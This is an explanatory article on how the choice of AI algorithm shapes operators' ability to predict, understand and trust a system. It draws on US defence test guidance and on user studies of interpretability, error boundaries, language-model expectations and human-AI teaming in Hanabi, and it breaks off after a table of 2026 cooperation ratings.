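# Choosing AI algorithms that operators can understand and trust, and testing them with users

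## What the choice of algorithm settles for the person operating the system

Algorithm selection is the choice of the method an AI system will use to reach its decisions. Engineers tend to make this choice early in a project and to judge the options by accuracy, speed and cost. The choice also determines much of what operators can know about the system, including whether they can predict what it will do and whether anyone can accurately explain to them why it did something. The subject falls under human-systems integration, the part of engineering that fits machines to the people who use them, and much of its vocabulary comes from defence testing.

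Suppose a soldier supervises three uncrewed supply trucks from a vehicle behind them. On the fourth day, the lead truck turns off its usual road onto a farm track. She has perhaps ten seconds to decide whether to press the stop button. To decide well, she has to know whether the truck will rejoin the road after the bend or carry on across the field with the other two behind it. She also has to know whether the route planner copes with wet farm tracks or tends to get trucks stuck on them. It would also help a great deal to know why the truck turned, because she should let it go if there is a crater in the road ahead but stop it if mud on the camera lens has made a clear road look blocked.

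A better screen helps with some of this. It can draw the planned route on a map, which shows the soldier where the truck will go in the next minute. What else it can truthfully show depends on the algorithm. If the planner follows written rules, such as leaving the road when an obstacle covers more than half of it, the screen can display the rule and the measurement that triggered it, and the soldier can check both against what she sees. If the truck instead runs a *learned policy*, a rule for choosing actions that the system acquired through training, the screen has no written rule to display. The truck turned left because multiplying and adding a few million numbers gave "left" a higher score than "straight on". Another program may be able to produce a readable explanation, but that may not be the actual reason the truck turned.

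### The basic terms

The truck's planner is an *AI decision-maker*, a system that selects or recommends a decision from information about its surroundings. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) chose a similarly broad definition in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses' roadmap for testers, because they worried that narrower ones leave out systems that are hard to test. They report that a Pentagon AI centre asked acquisition programmes to say whether they involved AI, and none replied, although the centre's own count of such programmes ran to several hundred.

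The *operator* is the person who uses, supervises or directs the system in real operations. Military documents often use the terms "warfighter" or "operational user". The *tester* gathers evidence on whether the system and its operators work well together. A *candidate algorithm* is one of several methods that could make the system's decisions. The tester compares these methods before anyone commits to one.

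The operator of an AI system works with a particular model, and the choice of algorithm only narrows down what kind of model that can be. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the binding procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, distinguishes an algorithm from the model that results from running it on data. The same learning algorithm, with the same training inputs, can produce different models on different runs.

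A *mental model* is the operator's working idea of how the system decides, which she uses to predict what it will do. It need not be right in every detail. For the soldier, a crude model that predicts well is more useful than a correct one that she cannot apply in ten seconds. The corresponding property of the system is *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict its output for a given input. *Boundary awareness* is the operator's knowledge of where the system works well and where it fails. She may have a good mental model of the truck on dry roads and still not know that it fails in snow.

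*Trust* is the belief that one can depend on the system when something is at stake. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, and either can occur without the other. An operator may rely on a system she distrusts because she has no time to check its output, while another may praise the system in a questionnaire but redo its work by hand. Trust is *calibrated* when it is high where the system performs well and low where it does not. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a handbook for government test teams, describes calibration in terms of behaviour, requiring the operator's reliance to match the system's performance. A mismatch can result from automation bias (trusting too much) or algorithm aversion (trusting too little).

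The choice of algorithm matters because it affects *team performance*, the results the operator and system achieve together. The guidebook defines a trustworthy model partly as one that the people working with it will dependably use correctly. By that definition, a very accurate planner is not yet trustworthy if soldiers keep stopping it for no good reason.

### The 2024 guidance

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office produced four frameworks for testing AI in April 2024 and announced them that May (CDAO, 2024). They cover models, systems integration, operational use and human-systems integration. The last of these contains the office's advice on choosing algorithms.

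The office claims that interface design alone cannot make a complex, unpredictable system understandable, and that many algorithms do not translate into explanations people understand. It concludes that testers should evaluate candidate algorithms with operational users "early and often".

The conclusion also depends on the premise that engineers cannot tell which algorithms operators will understand without testing them on users. If they could, a design review would be enough and soldiers would not need to take part. The premise is plausible, because a person who has read hundreds of decision trees is a poor judge of how one looks to somebody who has read none. The office applies the same reasoning to training, which it wants testers to assess with representative users rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews.

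People can learn from experience what a machine will do without knowing how it works, as they do with a lift or a gearbox, provided it behaves similarly in similar situations. Many machine-learning models don't. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, they can be sensitive to changes of input that no human can detect, and a small change can produce a very different output. The soldier may have watched the truck pass forty puddles without incident, but if the forty-first looks the same to her and the planner registers it as different, she has little basis for predicting what the truck will do. Where a learned system does behave regularly, the case for relying on experience is stronger, but only a trial with users will show which sort of system one has.

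The claim about interfaces is also easy to overstate, since the route on the soldier's map was a product of interface design and told her something useful she hadn't known. A screen works well for showing the actions a system has planned, provided the system forms a plan before it acts. It helps much less with limits that nobody has found yet, because designers can't display what they don't know.

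The guidance is not binding policy, and it doesn't give a detailed procedure. The office discusses kinds of measurement and the use of events with users, but testers have to decide for themselves how many candidate algorithms to compare and how bad a result should be before they drop one.

### Explanation, traceability and transparency

"The operator should be able to understand why" can mean several things, and the guidance keeps three of them apart.

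An *explanation* is the system's account of why it took a particular action, such as a message on the soldier's screen that there is an obstacle ahead. According to the guidebook, the office defines explainable AI as AI that gives the causal reasons for an output in a way operators can understand. A message doesn't meet this definition if it gives no cause, or if only a programmer could understand the cause it gives.

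*Traceability* means that other people can follow the reasons for an action back to their source. An investigator with the truck's logs, the exact version of the model and the training data might work out in two weeks why it turned. That is valuable after an accident, but it doesn't help an operator who has ten seconds to decide whether to press the stop button.

*Transparency* is general knowledge of how the system decides, which a person can have before the system takes any particular action. People build their mental models of the system from this knowledge. If the soldier knows that the planner treats every unfamiliar object as solid, she can predict some of its detours and discount some of its alarms.

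A system can have any of these without the others. A planner that follows ten written rules and has no display is transparent to everyone who has read the rules, though it explains nothing during operation. An opaque planner can produce a stream of fluent messages. An *interpretable model* is one whose working a person can read and follow, so the explanation can come directly from that working. An opaque model needs a separate method to produce a *post hoc explanation* after the model has produced its output. The *fidelity* of that explanation, meaning how closely it matches what the model really does, then becomes important, but the operator cannot judge it from the message. A plausible but wrong explanation may well do more harm than none, since she will build it into her mental model and use it next time.

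Official documents do not use "transparent" and "traceable" consistently. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI include one called "traceable", which requires auditable methods and documents but also requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, which amounts to transparency. Porter and colleagues also use "transparency", but largely in relation to testers, who cannot infer what a black box would do in situations they have not tried. They add that commercial secrecy can make an otherwise transparent system a black box to testers, and that this had already happened with several systems by 2020. When a supplier calls a system transparent, it is therefore worth asking whether that means transparent to operators, to testers or to both.

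### Why a late discovery is expensive

Suppose the truck trials take place a year before delivery and show that the soldiers cannot predict what the planner will do. If the screen is at fault, the developers can redesign it without changing the truck's decisions, so the evidence already collected about its driving still counts. If the algorithm is at fault, replacing it changes those decisions, and much of that evidence no longer applies.

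Changing the algorithm can mean changing how the system is tested, because different designs need different tests and often different test facilities, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems. Machine learning generally needs a denser sampling of possible inputs than hand-written software does. Test methods also differ between supervised learning, where developers supply the right answers in advance, and reinforcement learning, where the system learns from the results of its own sequences of choices. A new model may need new data, which somebody has to verify and approve. A simulator that the department has already approved for conventional software needs fresh validation before it can be used with a learned model, and it may fail. Operators also have to replace their mental model of the system.

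Retraining the same algorithm on new data changes how it performs, and developers generally cannot predict how much or in what way. Replacing the algorithm is a larger change, and its effects are also hard to predict.

Porter and colleagues conclude that designers can build transparency in from the start, or testers can try to make up for its absence in early testing, which they call the less desirable option. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a January 2021 workshop held by a University of Maryland laboratory, describes the human as often an afterthought in AI development and predicts that continuous feedback from operators will save money on later redesigns. These conclusions rest on the judgement of experienced people rather than on measured costs, which would be useful to have.

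The guidebook describes an analysis by Cummings (2024) of two failures at Cruise, a self-driving car company. In one, a car dragged and gravely injured a pedestrian, and in the other, a car collided with an articulated bus. Among the causes was a reliance on neural networks that could not predict knock-on effects, such as what happens after a pedestrian steps in front of another vehicle. Redesigning a display would not have fixed that. Cruise essentially shut down its operations after the pedestrian was injured. The case shows how serious the consequences can be when an algorithm's limits are discovered on the road, but it does not prove that a different algorithm would have saved the company, because Cummings also found fault with the oversight, maps and testing.

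The design that operators understand best may not perform best, so a team that commits to it early may give up some performance. One way to avoid this choice, described in the guidebook, is to pair a high-performing learned component with a weaker one that is known to be safe, and add an overseer that switches between them. This adds more parts to test, and the operator also has to predict when the system will switch.

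### What has come since

CDAO appears to have issued nothing newer on algorithm selection. In July 2026 its *Testing and Evaluation* page still listed the four frameworks from 2024. The page also had six self-assessment questions for programmes, on topics such as metrics, component tests and monitoring, but none covered whether operators understand the system.

The office's orders have changed, though. In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out to refocus the office on speeding up seven AI projects. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, the office is now also in charge of eliminating "blockers", meaning policies or other barriers to experimenting with AI and fielding it. A programme manager in a hurry could easily treat user trials as one of these barriers.

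Guidebooks from other parts of the department also address these choices. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems repeats the phrase "early and often", but applies it to whole AI-enabled capabilities, whereas the 2024 advice was about candidate algorithms. It treats the choice between machine learning and hand-written software as a trade-off between expected performance and the cost and schedule of testing, with little attention to the operator's understanding, which was the point of the original advice. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that eliminate or greatly reduce the operator's role. Porter and colleagues observe that somebody still gives such a system its initial orders. That person also needs to know what the system will do with them.

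The December 2024 manual, which is the binding text, requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating range, including when it leaves the range in which it is expected to perform well. This is close to what the soldier needs, but the testing applies to AI models as integrated with the rest of the system, by which time somebody has already chosen the algorithm. A programme could therefore comply in full without ever showing its users more than one algorithm. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover a truck whose planner came from reinforcement learning. The rules may soon change. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its test policies for weapon systems by the end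 of the year.

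## Predicting a model that gives one answer at a time

The simplest AI decision-makers take in one case, return one answer and stop. A *classifier* returns a label, a *scorer* returns a number and a *recommender* returns a suggestion. The supply truck's planner might contain a classifier that labels each farm track passable or impassable before the planner chooses a route.

People can predict such a model most easily if it uses few inputs and each input has the same effect whatever the others are. Prediction is also easier if small changes in a case change the output only slightly, if the same case always gets the same answer, and if the model's mistakes occur in cases that people can describe in a few words, such as "steep tracks after heavy rain". Giving a model these properties sometimes makes it less accurate.

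### From rule lists to language models

Suppose the track classifier uses three inputs: the last day's rain, the slope and the truck's load. A *rule list* applies written rules in order until one fits. This one has three:

1. If the slope is over 15 degrees, the track is impassable.
2. Otherwise, if the rain is over 20 mm and the load is over 5 tonnes, the track is impassable.
3. Otherwise, the track is passable.

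If a track slopes 8 degrees and has had 22 mm of rain, and the truck carries 6 tonnes, rule 1 doesn't apply but rule 2 does, so the output is "impassable". The soldier can work this out in her head, and she can also see that taking off a tonne would make the track passable. The output can change abruptly, since 20 mm and 21 mm of rain can get opposite answers although the mud is much the same, but she can see from the rules where the answer changes.

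A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a label. A small tree is about as easy to follow as a rule list. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) remark in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that hardly anyone would find a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five, but that it is unclear whether designers should aim first for fewer nodes or for shorter paths.

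A *tree ensemble* combines many trees, for instance by majority vote. Here is a tiny one for the same job:

- Tree A: impassable if the rain is over 18 mm and the load is over 5.5 tonnes.
- Tree B: impassable if the slope is over 10 degrees or the rain is over 25 mm.
- Tree C: impassable if the load is over 7 tonnes, or if the slope is over 6 degrees and the rain is over 20 mm.

For the same track and truck, trees A and C give "impassable" and tree B gives "passable", so the majority vote is "impassable". This matches the rule list's answer, but the soldier learns much less from it. Suppose she wants to know how much rain is too much. The limit is 20 mm for this truck on this track, 25 mm if she takes off a tonne, and 18 mm with the full load on a 12-degree slope. All three numbers appear in the trees, but she has to work through every tree to find out which one applies. A real ensemble can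 have hundreds of trees, most of them deeper than these.

The rain limit changes because the inputs interact. A *linear score* has no interactions, since it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used one to price flats in New York at $350,000 for each bathroom plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000. A second bathroom adds $350,000 to a flat of any size. A *generalized additive model* replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so a second bathroom might add a lot and a fifth almost nothing. A person can still read each curve separately, but needs the charts and some addition to get the exact output.

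A *deep network* passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, and any input can change the effect of any other. Nobody can run one by hand, so people predict its output by comparing a new case with cases they have already seen. A *language model* is a deep network that produces text. It can be even harder to predict, because most products choose its words partly at random and users can type anything.

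*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this difficulty can be measured by counting the operations needed to run a model on a given input. As the count rose, the study's 1,000 participants became less accurate at working out the model's output and at judging whether a small change to the input would alter it. The rule list above needs at most three comparisons, while a deep network can need millions of multiplications.

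### Complexity that slows people down

Rule lists of the same length can differ a good deal in how easy they are to use. Lage and colleagues wrote rule sets by hand about the food preferences and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In six online experiments, people used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether changing one fact would alter it. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed data from fewer than 400, mostly because the rest failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already follow the rules.

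Newly defined concepts slowed people down most. Going from one to five of them could add around 20 seconds to an answer, while making the rules longer added around 10. Repeating the same condition in several rules added a few seconds at most, although designers of rule-learning algorithms have worked hard to avoid this. People were also faster when a rule spelled out a concept each time than when the rule set named it and defined it separately, which surprised the researchers. On this evidence, the author of a rule list for truck crews should write "over 20 mm of rain and over 5 tonnes" rather than invent a category called "poor going". Soldiers who had used that category for years might do well with it, and Lage and colleagues leave open how much familiarity matters.

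Participants were slowest on questions about a changed fact in five of the six experiments, and least accurate on them in all six. This is a problem because operators often need to answer such questions, for example whether the system would still refuse if they unloaded a tonne.

The extra complexity had no clear effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and they took the time they needed. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower. A soldier with ten seconds to decide does not have another 20 to spend on unfamiliar terms, so she would probably make mistakes or not consult the rules at all.

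### Visible working and unnoticed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its errors. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either the predicted price alone or the weights as well. The researchers chose the flats and rounded the predictions so that nearly every comparison involved the same flat with the same predicted price. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how they presented the model.

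In the main experiment, 1,250 people each estimated the prices of twelve flats. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. Showing people a long formula can therefore make a model harder to predict.

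Being able to predict the model better did not help people use it better. On ordinary flats, they followed the simple visible model no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights, although copying either model's estimate would have been more accurate than adjusting it. They reported slightly more confidence in the simple model, but that difference did not appear in a second experiment.

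The most troubling result came from an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, because it doesn't account for how little use three bathrooms are in a one-bedroom flat. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

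The researchers considered two explanations. People may have been too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout. Or, since those who could see the weights had just made a good guess at the model's price, that high figure may have raised their own estimates. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. A fourth experiment left out the step of guessing the model's price, and the difference came back, so that guess cannot fully explain it. Some participants in the fourth experiment also saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

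The participants were members of the public pricing flats with one kind of model, and trained operators might react differently. But the study undermines the assumption that operators can be relied on to catch a model's errors if they are shown how it reaches its answers. A warning that a case is unlike those the model learned from may help them more, provided that developers can build a reliable way to detect such cases.

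### Errors that fit in a few words

Two models can be equally accurate and make very different mistakes. One may fail on every steep track after rain and nowhere else, while another fails on tracks with nothing obvious in common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the division between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. A boundary is *parsimonious* if a short description captures it. It is *stochastic* if the description fits only some of the time, so that the model is occasionally right where the description predicts a mistake, or wrong where it doesn't. A boundary can also look random to an operator because the model uses a measurement she cannot see.

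Bansal and colleagues studied these properties with a game. Participants decided whether objects on a production line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a button to get the right answer instead. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Since the game assigned the defects arbitrarily, players could not learn to spot them and could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

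Players scored better when Marvin erred on one combination of features (such as red squares) than on two (such as red squares and small circles). Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because players had more possible patterns to rule out. Even an easy case, with only three features and a perfectly consistent error, took one player time to work out. Her Marvin failed on all small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about half the game to conclude that colour was irrelevant.

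Inconsistent errors hurt players' choices more. Players still improved with practice when Marvin was always right outside the problem region and usually, but not always, wrong inside it. When it was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it, the share of players choosing the better action stayed near half. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting advice outside the region then earned an average of only one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with four cents when Marvin was always right there, so players who kept pressing the button lost little.

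The game probably makes error boundaries look easier to learn than they are. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed. Players also received feedback after every decision. The soldier rarely does, because if the truck avoids a track, nobody finds out whether it would have got through.

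Even so, the advice to developers is sensible. If two algorithms are about equally accurate, developers should prefer the one whose errors are simpler and more consistent. They can't identify it from accuracy figures, so somebody has to check which cases each algorithm gets wrong.

### Knowing when a model fails without knowing how it works

Players of the Marvin game did well without knowing how Marvin reached its answers. Operators, too, may need to know only when a model fails. Bansal and colleagues distinguish this from knowing how the model works, and note that an explanation of its workings may not reveal when it will go wrong. The flat-price experiments also suggest that paying attention to how a model works can distract people from the case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test how a model performs on different groups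 of cases and tell users the results.

The objection is mostly right for a soldier using a track classifier. A warning such as "It misjudges steep tracks after heavy rain" fits on a card taped to the dashboard, and she can use it in ten seconds.

Somebody has to find out what to write on the card. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their model's weak point by reading its formula. The large weight on bathrooms showed them what sort of flat would get an absurd price. They say that this would have been much harder with an opaque model. A tester who cannot read the model will miss failures in conditions that she did not think to try.

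The card also covers only the test conditions. If the trucks move north in winter, a soldier who knows that the classifier uses rain, slope and load can work out that it doesn't use snow, while one who has only a list of past failures has no reason to expect trouble. So operators can often manage with a good description of the failures, as long as the errors are regular enough to describe and the conditions stay the same, but testers have good reason to want a model they can read.

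### What people expect of language models

Nobody can give users a readable account of how a language model works, and it has too many possible tasks to list on a card. People have to use the answers they have seen to guess where it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess.

An ordinary test score averages a model's results over a fixed set of questions. It is the sum of p(x)·t(x), where p(x) is the share of question x in the test and t(x) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In real use, people choose the questions, so the average that matters to them replaces p(x) with h(x|f), the share of question x among those they give to the model f. Because this share depends on what people believe about the model, a model with a higher test score can produce worse results in use.

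In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tries both may conclude that the first is useful only for arithmetic and that the second is good at mathematics in general. If she then uses the first only for arithmetic but gives the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first gets everything right and the second gets a third of its answers wrong. She would have been better off with the first model, even though the second is at least as good on every question.

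To study how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur were regular enough for a small language model to predict, and wrong answers were more likely than right ones to cause them.

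The researchers used that small model as a stand-in for people and compared its predictions with the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 matched the predictions best for a user willing to rely on any answer that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest model, but it came last for a user who required 99%. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

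That conclusion deserves some caution because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% setting, and GPT-4 still led at 90%. At 99%, the scoring rule counts wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones, so the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. By that reading, the stand-in gave every model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions that the model got wrong. People were poor at foreseeing the failures of all eight models, which matters more than how the models ranked.

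The particular models behind these results are now out of date. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match and then failed on a nearly identical problem. Current models mostly avoid such errors, but their remaining failures can be just as hard to foresee. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the connected parts of a picture, on which three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its high rankings in reasoning and coding. Nobody was asked to predict these scores, but a user who assumed that a model good at hard programming could also count shapes would have been badly wrong. Later models may do better on these tasks, but users have no obvious way to tell which other tasks those models will fail.

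*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that a model is more reliable in some areas than others and that users can't tell at first which areas those are. The model's usefulness then depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the reliable areas. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) distinguishes between how well a model's strengths and weaknesses match users' prior expectations and how certain users are about where the weaknesses lie. If the match is good, users can generalize from fewer examples. The paper's exploratory analysis found that whether errors fell on easy or hard tasks mattered mainly for people who rarely follow news and other content about AI, so testers who recruit only enthusiasts could miss the effect.

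Users may also be wrong about what kind of system they are using. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes earlier research in which people commonly expected an AI assistant to choose its tools by fixed rules, like a decision tree or a database lookup. Someone who expects this will treat one success as proof that the assistant can always do the task. The paper also cites a study in which people assumed that generated code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs, so a general disclaimer is unlikely to correct such misconceptions.

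The model itself could also warn the user. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident. Most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Claude models were an exception. When given examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not. A model's estimate of its own chance of success could therefore help a user decide which answers to check first, but she should expect more failures than the estimate implies.

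## Predicting a system that acts over many steps

A track classifier labels one track and stops, but the planner that uses the label picks a road, drives down it and picks again at the next junction. Each choice affects which choices come later. Researchers call such a system an *agent*. Its operator has to predict a sequence of actions, which can be hard even when each choice on its own is fairly easy to guess.

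Suppose the soldier can predict the lead truck's choice at any junction 95% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that she correctly predicts ten junctions in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and for twenty it is about 36%. Her chances can be lower than this, because one unexpected turn puts the truck on a road where her remaining predictions no longer apply. But if every route ends at the same depot, she may get half the turns wrong and still know where the truck will be at nightfall, which is enough for arranging the unloading but not for deciding whether to press the stop button.

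An agent may also store information that the operator never saw. Suppose the truck passes a fallen tree at noon and its planner marks the road as blocked. At four o'clock another soldier takes over, sees an open road on her map and cannot work out why the truck won't use it. The screen can list blocked roads if the planner stores them as map entries, but a learned policy may store its memory as a few hundred unlabelled numbers that she couldn't interpret.

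### Conventions that no person shares

Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go and StarCraft. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works less well for training teammates. In the paper's competitive example, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, it plans for a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but if the person makes a mistake, both players get 1, the worst possible result.

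Copies of an agent can also settle on signals that mean nothing to anyone else. The standard example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they build five coloured piles, each in order from 1 to 5. Players may communicate only through hints, each of which points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A copy of the agent would play that card, but a person would look at their cards of the hinted colour.

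Learned agents can score drastically lower with unfamiliar partners. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that pairs of learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected published results for many agents in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. One agent, called SAD, averaged 24.0 with a copy of itself and 3.0 with unfamiliar AI partners. A modified version averaged 21.1 with unfamiliar AI partners but only 9.2 with people. The researchers warn that test conditions varied, but the gap is too large to ignore. Good results with unfamiliar AI partners are therefore not enough to show that an agent works well with people.

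### Four planners at the same fork

Suppose a flood closes the main road and the lead truck comes to a fork, with a farm track on the left and a forest road on the right. The kind of planner determines what the soldier can use to predict the truck's choice.

If the planner follows hand-written rules, the operator can remember the relevant rule. If the rule is to take the widest passable road, she knows before the truck turns that it will go into the forest. Prediction is easier still if the rules resemble what she would do herself. It is harder if there are hundreds of rules or if some depend on events before her watch began.

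A *search* or *planning* algorithm works out where different sequences of actions would lead and picks the one that scores best against a stated goal, such as reaching the depot soonest, so it needs no rule about forks. The soldier can try to predict its choice by asking which way she would go if only speed mattered. She will usually be right if one road is clearly faster and she knows as much about the roads as the planner does. If the planner estimates 41 minutes by the farm track and 43 by the forest road, she can't predict the choice from the goal alone, and a new weather report could reverse it.

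Some planners also replan after every step. Carroll and colleagues built one that computes a full plan for both players, carries out only the first action, and then computes a new plan based on the partner's actual move. If the truck's planner works this way, only the next move of the route on the soldier's map is fixed, and the rest may change.

With a learned policy, the soldier has to predict the truck's choice from what it did at forks that looked similar, because she has no rule or explicit comparison of the two roads to consult. Knowing what developers rewarded in training helps a little, but many styles of driving can earn a reward for fast deliveries, and she doesn't know which one the training produced. Any explanation of the choice would have to be post hoc.

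A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a route finder or a radio. The soldier can remember the instructions she gave it, and the agent can usually write out a plan in ordinary English, which is much easier to read than the internals of a learned policy. But the model generates each action from the instructions, the plan and whatever has happened since, so a plan to take the forest road does not guarantee that the truck will take it.

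### A rule-based and a learned teammate in a blind test

Siu and colleagues compared a hand-written AI teammate with a learned one in the card game Hanabi. The game suits this comparison because a player who receives a hint has to work out why the partner gave it. Hints are also scarce. A team starts with eight and earns one back by discarding a card or completing a pile. Three wrongly played cards end the game.

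The rule-based agent, SmartBot, scored higher when playing with copies of itself than any other rule-based Hanabi agent at the time. The learned agent, Other-Play, was trained with a kind of reinforcement learning designed to prevent private conventions. It held the record for the highest score with unfamiliar AI partners and had averaged 15.8 in a small earlier test with people. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it better.

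Twenty-nine adults took part by video conference. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which agent was which. After each game they rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a seven-point scale. At the end they answered eight questions comparing the two agents. Sessions lasted one and a half to two and a half hours.

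Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). With so few players and so much noise from the luck of the deck, this does not prove that the agents were equally good. Among the five people whose totals differed most between the agents, four did better with Other-Play. Scores also rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, so people were still learning.

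The ratings were far less balanced. In the direct comparison, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also judged it more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. Participants were split only on which agent caused more mental workload.

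Even the three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 people who rated themselves as experts gave the learned agent, Other-Play, lower marks than the ten novices did for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognizing familiar situations, which helps little when a partner's moves don't fit any pattern they know. These ratings matter for fielding because the first users of an AI system in real operations are likely to be experts.

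The researchers also point out that experience correlated significantly with score only in SmartBot games. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, barely differ.

Comments showed that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. After the agent failed to act on several hints, one participant remarked, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." A tester who saw only the workload score might have counted the low workload in the agent's favour.

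It is unclear how far the result applies beyond Hanabi, because few real tasks restrict communication so severely or make each player depend so heavily on the other's reasoning. Human players also usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, which they could not do with the agents in the experiment. Other-Play's training assumed a partner who had also prepared to play with strangers, and some versions of the agent still developed private signals, such as a colour hint that meant "discard your fifth card".

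Because the experiment used only one agent of each kind, it also cannot separate the effect of hand-written rules from the particular merits of SmartBot, whose rules follow common human conventions. A rule-based agent with strange rules might have done badly. Siu and colleagues also asked people whether they understood the agent but never asked them to predict its next move. The study is good evidence that people felt they understood SmartBot better. It is reasonable to guess that they could also predict its actions better, but a tester would want to check this directly.

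*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 241 people, in which the team's score again only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent.

### The 2026 Hanabi ratings

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) tested two new questionnaires with 94 students. Each student played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. One questionnaire covers how well a partner cooperates, including whether its intentions are clear, and the other covers the sense of being a team. Both use a scale from 1 to 6.

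| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Sense of teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 | 3.3 |

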